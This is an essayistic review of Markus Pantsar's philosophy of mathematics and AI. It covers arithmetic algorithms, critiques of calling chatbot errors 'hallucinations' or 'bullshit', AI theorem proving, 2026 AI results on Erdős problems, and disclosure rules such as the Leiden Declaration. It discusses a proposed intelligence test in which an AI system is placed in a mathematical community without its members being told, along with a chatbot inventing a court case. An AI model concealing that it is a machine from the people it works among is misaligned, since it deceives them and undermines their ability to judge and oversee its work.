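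Karatsuba's method replaces some products with extra additions and subtractions, and Fabry and Pantsar note that it becomes faster only for numbers that are hundreds of bits long. For four-digit numbers, long multiplication may well be the better choice for a computer too, so we can't conclude from this example that people learn a method that is worse for computers but better for them. We can learn little about the sums people actually do from a measure of how the number of steps grows for ever larger inputs.

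*The Complexity of Mental Integer Addition* (2020), which Pantsar wrote with Stefan Buijsman, followed this with a model of mental addition that uses a finer measure, suited to small numbers. In a later paper in *Minds and Machines*, Pantsar argued more generally that one should assess complexity for the algorithms and input sizes that matter to people.

The first joint paper also discusses lattice multiplication, which European textbooks taught in the fifteenth century. To multiply 235 by 28, you draw a grid of three columns and two rows and write one single-digit product in each cell, with its tens above a diagonal line and its ones below. Adding along the diagonals gives 6,580. Long multiplication uses the same six products in a different layout, but someone trained in one method may struggle with the other. Some teachers use the lattice with children who find the standard method difficult.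 Fabry and Pantsar infer that there is probably no universal human competence in solving mathematical problems.

They also say they know of no systematic study of which method helps which learners. This gap is serious because, without such a study, "humanly optimal" may mean little more than "customary". Schools teach long multiplication, for example, but this doesn't show that it suits their pupils best. Pantsar offers the term as a tool for building models and doesn't claim to have a general definition.

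### Whether pen and paper belong to competence

There is better evidence that layout affects how people calculate. Fabry and Pantsar cite an eye-tracking study by Robert Goldstone and colleagues, in which people tended to look first at the multiplication in expressions such as 2 + 3 × 4, wherever it appeared. David Landy and Goldstone varied the spacing of algebraic expressions and found that students were more accurate when the spacing matched the order of operations. Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock found that mathematicians looked back and forth between the lines of a proof more than students did, while students looked longer at the algebra.

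Chomsky could accept all of this and call it performance rather than competence. In a 2015 preface he wrote that people can display only a small part of their arithmetical competence without external aids, which does not make the competence itself small. Fabry and Pantsar think written symbols are part of the competence. They study what they call "enculturated competence", which people with similar training share, so they too set aside individual slips.

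Part of this disagreement is about how to use the word "competence". A follower of Marr could also assign the eye movements to the algorithmic level, whose existence Marr never denied. But Fabry and Pantsar are right that we cannot discover people's algorithms by looking up the optimal ones. Their approach may also explain mistakes better. An optimal algorithm for subtraction makes none, whereas a model of the school method can predict the errors children make when they borrow.

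### What makes a metaphor fail

Pantsar and Fabry's second joint paper, *Why mental metaphors do not help us understand chatbot mistakes*, appeared in *Synthese* in 2026. In it, they criticise the habit of saying that chatbots "hallucinate" or "bullshit" when they get facts wrong. The arguments below come from the preprint, *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry 2024), which also covered "confabulating".

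The preprint distinguishes a chatbot's factual errors from bugs. When a chatbot makes such an error, the software is usually running as its developers intended. They built it to be right most of the time, and it can go wrong when a fact does not fit the general patterns in its training data.

George Lakoff and Mark Johnson introduced conceptual metaphor theory in 1980. On their view, metaphors are a way of thinking as well as of speaking. We understand one domain, the target, by mapping onto it things we know from another, the source. People who think of the mind as a machine can say "I'm a little rusty today" and make themselves understood. Pantsar and Fabry add three ways in which a metaphor can fail:

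- The source and target are too different, as in "snakes are just big worms", which leaves out that snakes can kill you.
- Nobody has found a workable mapping between them, as in "mathematics is poetry".
- The source is itself unclear, as in "life is hell".

### Hallucinating

Pantsar and Fabry argue that "hallucinating" fails in all three ways. Researchers roughly agree that a hallucination is a perceptual experience without a matching stimulus, but they agree on little else. Some study visions, others study the voices that people with schizophrenia hear, and healthy people may also hallucinate after a bereavement. The source concept is therefore unclear. Requiring a clear source concept seems too strict, however, because psychologists also disagree about memory, and "computer memory" is still a good term.

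Pantsar and Fabry next object that only a conscious perceiver can hallucinate, and that there is no evidence that chatbots perceive anything. But metaphors routinely connect different kinds of thing, as when we call a mind "rusty" although it has no metal parts. The difference matters only if listeners wrongly conclude that the chatbot is conscious, which Pantsar and Fabry think is a danger. Hardly anyone believes that a thermostat has desires, but people who ask a chatbot for emotional advice may believe that it understands them.

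The objection about mapping is more convincing. Hallucination is a fault in perception, but a chatbot produces language, which in people is a kind of action. The word therefore suggests the wrong process, even to readers who know it is a metaphor.

"Confabulating" avoids this problem, since people confabulate by saying things. The journalist Benj Edwards preferred the word because it suggests filling a gap without meaning to deceive. Pantsar and Fabry reply that researchers define confabulation in several ways, and that in the sense closest to Edwards's, a person seems to remember an event from their own past, which chatbots don't have.

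### Bullshitting

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars, who care what the truth is and try to hide it, from bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) apply this distinction to chatbots and claim that "bullshit" is more accurate than rival terms. They call bullshit "hard" if speakers intend to mislead the audience about their aims, and "soft" if they don't. They hold that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind.

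They made their case to a wider public in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, which argues that chatbots bullshit rather than hallucinate. When Macbeth hallucinates a dagger, something has gone wrong, because his eyes normally show him what is there. But a chatbot that invents a court case, as one did for an American lawyer in 2023, is working as usual. It produces plausible text in the same way whether it is right or wrong, so on this view it is bullshitting even when it tells the truth.

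Pantsar and Fabry mainly object that the two domains are too different. Hicks and colleagues describe ChatGPT as "engaged in the business" of producing utterances and define soft bullshit in terms of the speaker's agenda, but a program has neither a business nor an agenda. For hard bullshit, Hicks and colleagues appeal to Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Pantsar and Fabry answer that describing a program *as if* it had intentions does not give it any. If the intention to deceive belongs to the developers instead, the metaphor is no longer about the chatbot, and Pantsar and Fabry see no evidence that OpenAI had that intention.

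### Indifference and blame

Much of this dispute is about whether being indifferent to truth requires a mind. Hicks and colleagues count chatbots as indifferent because they *cannot* care about truth. Pantsar and Fabry treat indifference as the attitude of an agent who could have cared. Frankfurt seems closer to Pantsar and Fabry. In a passage that appears in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, he writes that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about his enterprise, which leaves little room for soft bullshit.

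The weaker sense has a further problem. A pocket calculator cannot care about truth either, but nobody calls its answers bullshit, because its mechanism reliably gets them right. So the important feature of a chatbot is how weakly its method ties its text to the facts, and one can say that without mentioning indifference. This tie is stronger when a chatbot searches the web or runs a calculation before it answers, so such a chatbot fits the description less well than the ChatGPT of 2023.

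Pantsar and Fabry would drop these metaphors and call an output "inaccurate" or "factually incorrect", and they ask what we would lose by doing so. One answer is that these words describe only the output, whereas "bullshit" also describes how the chatbot produced it and so serves as a warning about correct answers too. A plain sentence about prediction could convey this, but it would be longer and harder to remember.

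Others have also looked for new vocabulary. Barreiro (2026), in *Quando as Máquinas "Pensam"*, proposes non-anthropomorphic terms for Portuguese, whose speakers also say that a system "hallucinates". The computer scientist Murray Shanahan suggests a different metaphor, according to Imperial College London's *Altering our language can help us deal with the intelligence of chatbots*. He would think of a chatbot as an actor who plays a character, which keeps the human comparison but reminds users that the character is not a person.

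The two sides also disagree about which word best shows who is responsible for errors, although both distrust "hallucination". Scientific American's contributors worry that treating a program as an agent shifts blame away from its users and programmers. Pantsar and Fabry suspect that "hallucination" suits companies that don't want to admit a weakness in their product. They point out that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its GPT-4 report that the term might mislead people, but kept using it.

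"Bullshit" sounds more like an accusation, but someone who calls a chatbot's answer that is accusing the chatbot. Saying "the program gave a wrong answer" makes it natural to ask who built the program and who relied on it. Neither the preprint nor the article reports an experiment on whom readers blame after reading each word, so the advantage of plain language is plausible but untested. The choice of word hardly matters in the lawyer's case, since he was responsible for checking the citations in his own brief.

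## Whether machines can do mathematics as people do

Pantsar had long asked how people come to understand quantities and how mathematicians decide which theorems are worth proving. In his single-authored papers on AI, he asks the same questions about machines.

### Networks that learn quantities

Computers already calculate far better than people, so it is not obvious why anyone would want one that does arithmetic as people do. Pantsar discusses this in *Developing Artificial Human-Like Arithmetical Intelligence (and Why)*, which PhilPeople lists under *Minds and Machines* for 2023. One suggested reason is that such a machine could help explain how people develop arithmetic. Pantsar argues that we have to ask whether it could do so already at the level of proto-arithmetic, before any symbols are used.

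The machines he has in mind are artificial neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Ivilin Stoianov and Marco Zorzi, and later Alberto Testolin and colleagues, found that networks could learn from pictures to tell quantities apart much as young children do. Other researchers extended the approach to counting. But Pantsar (2024) noted in *Theorem proving in artificial neural networks* that these networks still could not add even small whole numbers.

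A child and a neural network may reach the same answer in different ways. If a network trained only on pictures develops a child's abilities and makes a child's mistakes, then pictures can be enough to produce both, but children may still acquire them differently.

### Theorems worth proving

The theorem-proving paper, published in the *European Journal for Philosophy of Science*, is about a much more advanced skill. Conventional theorem provers derive consequences from axioms by fixed rules. One could list a million theorems, but hardly any would interest a mathematician. Pantsar asks what it would take to build an "autonomous automated theorem prover", a system that finds and proves theorems of interest to people with almost no human contribution. In the Lean community's chat, Jason Rute (2024) was amused that Pantsar needed the word "autonomous". Pantsar needed it because he counts interactive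 provers, which work with a person, as automated.

Programmers have tried to approximate mathematical taste in automated provers by making them look for short proofs. But there are several ways to measure shortness, including the number of lines, the number of symbols in each line and how the inferences branch. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of symbols, would replace these with a single measure, but no general method can calculate it. A short proof may also establish something trivial. Fermat's Last Theorem owes much of its importance to the centuries that mathematicians spent on it, which a program can't detect from the formula alone.

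A neural network might pick up such standards from examples without anyone stating them. Pantsar's main evidence that networks could handle symbols at all was a 2019 study by Guillaume Lample and François Charton. They trained a network on about 200 million formulas and tested it on 5,000 calculus problems. It solved nearly all the integrals and did better on them than Mathematica, a standard commercial program. Pantsar also reports objections from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who argued that the network handled only some of the problems Mathematica can solve, sometimes wrote formulas that made no sense, and depended on fifty years of earlier symbolic software.

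A shortage of data was the obstacle that worried Pantsar most. Anyone can generate millions of equations, but mathematicians have produced far fewer interesting theorems, and generating more would require already knowing what makes a theorem interesting. He described the autonomous prover as "in the realm of science fiction" for now, though he did not think it impossible.

If such a prover were built, Pantsar proposes that mathematicians treat its proofs as they treat proofs by people. He calls this the "community approach". He also considers letting a system submit papers to referees who do not know that a machine wrote them.

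### A test without deception

Could mathematicians come to regard such a system as intelligent? In Alan Turing's test, a person puts written questions to a human and a machine, and the machine passes if the person cannot reliably tell which is which. In 2014 the chatbot Eugene Goostman fooled 33% of its judges by posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy. This persona made its odd answers seem excusable, and few researchers took its success as a sign of intelligence.

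In *Intelligence is not deception*, Pantsar (2025) criticises the Turing test for relying on deception. Some birds deceive predators by pretending to be injured, which most biologists regard as instinct, and a machine might be intelligent but bad at passing for a person. He proposes a "Community-based intelligence test" in which testers introduce an AI system into an online community without telling its members, let it take part in the community's ordinary work, and then find out whether anyone recognised it as a machine.

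Pantsar thinks that intelligence takes many forms and that the experts in a field can best judge the form their field requires. Mathematicians are his main example. In *How to Recognize Artificial Mathematical Intelligence in Theorem Proving* (2025), published in *Topoi*, he imagines an AI that proves interesting theorems and presents them in papers as a human author would. If it did this undetected for a couple of years, it would pass his test. The test does not require general intelligence.

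Pantsar admits that the test still involves some deception, because the testers have to give the system a name, an email address and perhaps a university. He distinguishes this from designing the system's answers to deceive. A mathematical AI would have the same goal as its colleagues, which is to produce good mathematics.

This is an improvement on Goostman's guinea pig, but the system still passes by going unnoticed. One that wrote excellent papers a hundred times faster than anyone else would be noticed and fail. Pantsar also mentions a version that avoids this problem and fits his purpose better, in which members rate each other's intelligence and the system passes if it is rated no lower than the rest.

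Pantsar wants the test to counter "meat chauvinism", the dogma that only biological systems can be intelligent. If a system passed and people still refused to call it intelligent, he thinks we should either accept that they are wrong or reserve the word for psychology and biology. He has no plans to run the test, and says that anyone running it would first have to consider how a concealed machine might affect the community.

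### Models that predict and programs that check

In *Ethical guidelines for AI use in mathematical research*, a 2024 preprint, Pantsar concludes that language models do not reason as people do and are a poor fit for mathematics, where each step has to follow from the rules and not merely be likely. He gives the example of a puzzle in which a man and his goat want to cross a river and have a boat. Microsoft's chatbot Copilot answered with a five-part plan that also involved a cabbage. When the user pointed out that there was no cabbage, the next plan included a wolf. The training data contained the harder puzzle with the wolf and the cabbage many times, so the model predicted the words of its solution.

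His remedy is a hybrid, in which a language model proposes steps and a proof assistant checks them. Google DeepMind had just built one, called AlphaProof. Its developers adapted a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into the formal language of Lean, a proof assistant, producing some 100 million formal problems. AlphaProof then suggested proof steps, Lean checked them, and the developers used each success to train the model further. In July 2024, AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry scored 28 out of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, taking days to solve some of the problems.

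Pantsar distinguishes four things that mathematicians could do with such systems:

1. They could have them fill in the routine parts of a proof, much as programmers use ChatGPT.
2. They could look for new proofs of known theorems. The four-colour theorem, for example, says that four colours are enough for any map, but its proof has a computer go through a long list of cases, and many mathematicians would prefer one that shows *why* it is true.
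3. They could try to settle open conjectures, such as Goldbach's.
4. They could let the system come up with entirely new theorems and prove those.

Conventional provers could already help with routine steps to some degree. In the second and third uses, a person still chooses the theorem, so only the last requires the machine to judge what is interesting. Pantsar thought this judgment would be especially hard to learn because there are so few examples of interesting problems.

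### The results of 2026

In February 2026 a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have AI models solve ten research-level questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In May an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946, as Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) describes. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that the amateur Liam Price solved another Erdős problem by giving GPT-5.4 Pro only the problem statement.

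Math Scholar calls the overall progress stunning but says the systems still have many shortcomings and some perform much better than others. Quanta Magazine reports that by April 2026 some mathematicians were leaving universities for OpenAI, Google or start-ups such as Harmonic and Axiom Math.

Language models have done better at mathematics than Pantsar expected, as the solutions to the Erdős problems show. He had doubted OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length, because no rule-based system checked its answers, and he suspected that it would fail on unusual problems as other language models had. Yet many of the advances came from general-purpose language models without special mathematical training, as Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*. The models may still not reason as people do, but neither this nor the fact that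 they predict text implies that they will be bad at mathematics. Pantsar should have been well placed to see this, since he criticises Noam Chomsky for arguing that ChatGPT couldn't be intelligent because it works statistically.

The idea of a hybrid has held up better than his reason for it. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematical reasoning at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quanta Magazine that companies are interested in mathematics because it can add precision to the insights of machine learning. Proof assistants also help to train general-purpose models because they can check any number of solutions without human help, as Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues (2026) note in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a call to action on the use of AI in mathematical research. A model that works without a proof assistant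 may therefore have been trained with the help of one.

Pantsar correctly expected that machines would one day settle open conjectures, though it happened much sooner than "science fiction" suggests. He was also right that writing up the results would no longer be an obstacle. These examples do little to test his fourth use, because people had chosen the problems. In May 2026 Castelvecchi reported that the systems were still mostly reworking techniques from the literature. Even a wholly original proof of a known conjecture would not show that a machine can tell which new questions are worth asking.

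Pantsar does not seem to have revised his view in print. In an abstract for a 2025 workshop, *The need for ethical guidelines in mathematical research*, he repeats, almost unchanged, his claim that language models have found little use in mathematics. As of June 2026, PhilPeople listed no later paper of his on the subject.

### Judging a proof by its steps

Language models produce wrong proofs as well as right ones, so mathematicians need a way to tell them apart. Nobody can trace how a large neural network arrives at a suggestion. Pantsar thinks this "black box" problem matters less in mathematics than elsewhere, because a proof contains the evidence for its conclusion. We know very little about how mathematicians think either, and referees judge their proofs by checking whether each step follows. The steps a system prints may be unrelated to its internal processing, but this does not affect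 their validity.

Pantsar concedes that proofs can be difficult to check. For example, mathematicians never agreed on whether Shinichi Mochizuki's enormous proposed proof of the abc conjecture is correct. But a human wrote it, and Pantsar sees no reason to think that checking proofs by machines is an essentially different problem.

Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, do see a difference. They ask us to imagine a model that has never yet made a mistake, and argue that its record would not justify trusting its next proof. They adapt an example from Saul Kripke, who defined an operation much like this one:

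$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x + y \le N \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If N is larger than any sum we have checked, everything the model has done fits this operation as well as it fits addition. The same is true of our colleagues, but Tanswell and Berg reply that we share a biology and a culture with them and know from long experience that people rarely diverge like this. Models already fail in ways that nobody predicts. A good record therefore makes a model's theorems only probable. Tanswell and Berg compare this to the Miller–Rabin test, which can make it as likely as you like that a number is prime without proving it.

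This is a good argument against accepting a theorem just because the model is usually right. However, Pantsar wants mathematicians to judge each proof, which they can do without knowing how the model will behave next time. If the model has learned a deviant form of addition, the error will appear in some step of the proof, where a careful reader or a proof assistant can catch it.

Tanswell and Berg's second argument is more damaging because it concerns careful readers. They use the writer Cory Doctorow's term "reverse centaur" for an arrangement in which the machine does the creative work and a person watches for mistakes. People are bad at this, and they get worse as mistakes become rarer. Mathematicians also know where their colleagues tend to make mistakes, but a model may make one anywhere, even in a routine phrase that any competent mathematician would get right, and its confident style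 makes the error harder to see. Tanswell and Berg add that every test of models they know of used problems whose answers the researchers already had, which makes checking much easier than it is for a new theorem.

A proof assistant does not get tired, but Tanswell and Berg argue that it can check only what it receives. If a language model translates an ordinary proof into formal language, it may produce a valid proof of a different or trivial theorem. Somebody would have to check the translation, and that person would again be a reverse centaur. Alper and colleagues also think the difficulty with formal proofs lies in translating between human and computer versions of a concept. According to Scientific American, software from the company Math, Inc. can correct minor errors in the papers it formalises. This is useful, but the proof the computer verifies may then differ slightly from the one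 the author wrote.

Still, the reader of a formally checked proof has much less to do than Tanswell and Berg suggest. The reader must check that the theorem and the definitions it uses mean what the paper claims, but can leave the steps of the proof to the machine. When the field is new, this may take expertise, but it is usually much quicker than checking the whole proof. Pantsar's confidence therefore seems justified for papers that come with checkable code, but without such code, refereeing a machine's work differs from refereeing a person's more than he recognizes.

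### Titles and authors

Pantsar based his rules for using AI in mathematics on six guidelines that David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini wrote for science in general. He wants mathematicians to report every use of AI on the mathematical content of a paper, including the use of software to check proofs, which current practice does not require. He also wants them to name the system, say why they used it and mark the parts it produced.

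Pantsar also wants a paper's title to show how AI was used. If a system proves a known theorem or a conjecture, the title should include "an AI-generated proof". If the system also came up with the theorem, the title should include "an AI-generated theorem and proof". If AI helped extensively with the routine parts, the paper would be "an AI-assisted proof", and he leaves it to mathematicians to decide what counts as extensive.

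In the theorem-proving paper, Pantsar expected AI systems to appear as co-authors and even as sole authors, though he asked how this could work. In the preprint, he holds that no AI system should be an author and requires a human one, so that somebody is accountable for the result. He adds that the author's main role may eventually be to answer for the paper and explain it. But a person who contributed nothing to a proof may not understand it well enough to explain it.

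Pantsar admits that such rules would be hard to enforce. In 2023 OpenAI's own detector recognised only 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. If half of all submissions were AI-written, about one in four of the texts it flagged would be the work of humans.

The *Leiden Declaration*, dated 2 June 2026, also calls on mathematicians to disclose their tools, including proof assistants, and holds that credit and responsibility belong only to humans. It grew out of a September 2025 conference at Leiden University's Lorentz Center, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. Pantsar was not a member of the working group, and the overlap does not show that he influenced the declaration, since many journals and professional organisations already had guidelines on disclosure.

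Two months after the declaration's release, Silicon Reckoner's *mathematics is not rational really* described it as "something of a consensus among mathematicians". The blog's author, Michael Harris, helped write the declaration, so he is hardly neutral, but more than 2,600 people have signed it. Collas (2026) cites the declaration's call to take part in public debate as a reason for a working mathematician to write about AI.

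The drafters prefer a separate section on tools to a label in the title. The section has room for details, but people who see only a list of references would miss it. One could easily require both, although the label will tell readers little if most proofs come to need it. The declaration also covers matters that Pantsar hardly discusses, such as the use of published work as training data without consent, technology companies' influence on what mathematicians study, and the announcement of results in press releases before review.

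The two proposals differ most clearly over a case like Liam Price's. Under the declaration, he would receive the credit and would have to look for the earlier work the model had drawn on. Pantsar's label would also show readers at once that Price had not found the proof himself. But the label would rule out running Pantsar's intelligence test on published papers, because the test works only if mathematicians do not know the author is a machine.
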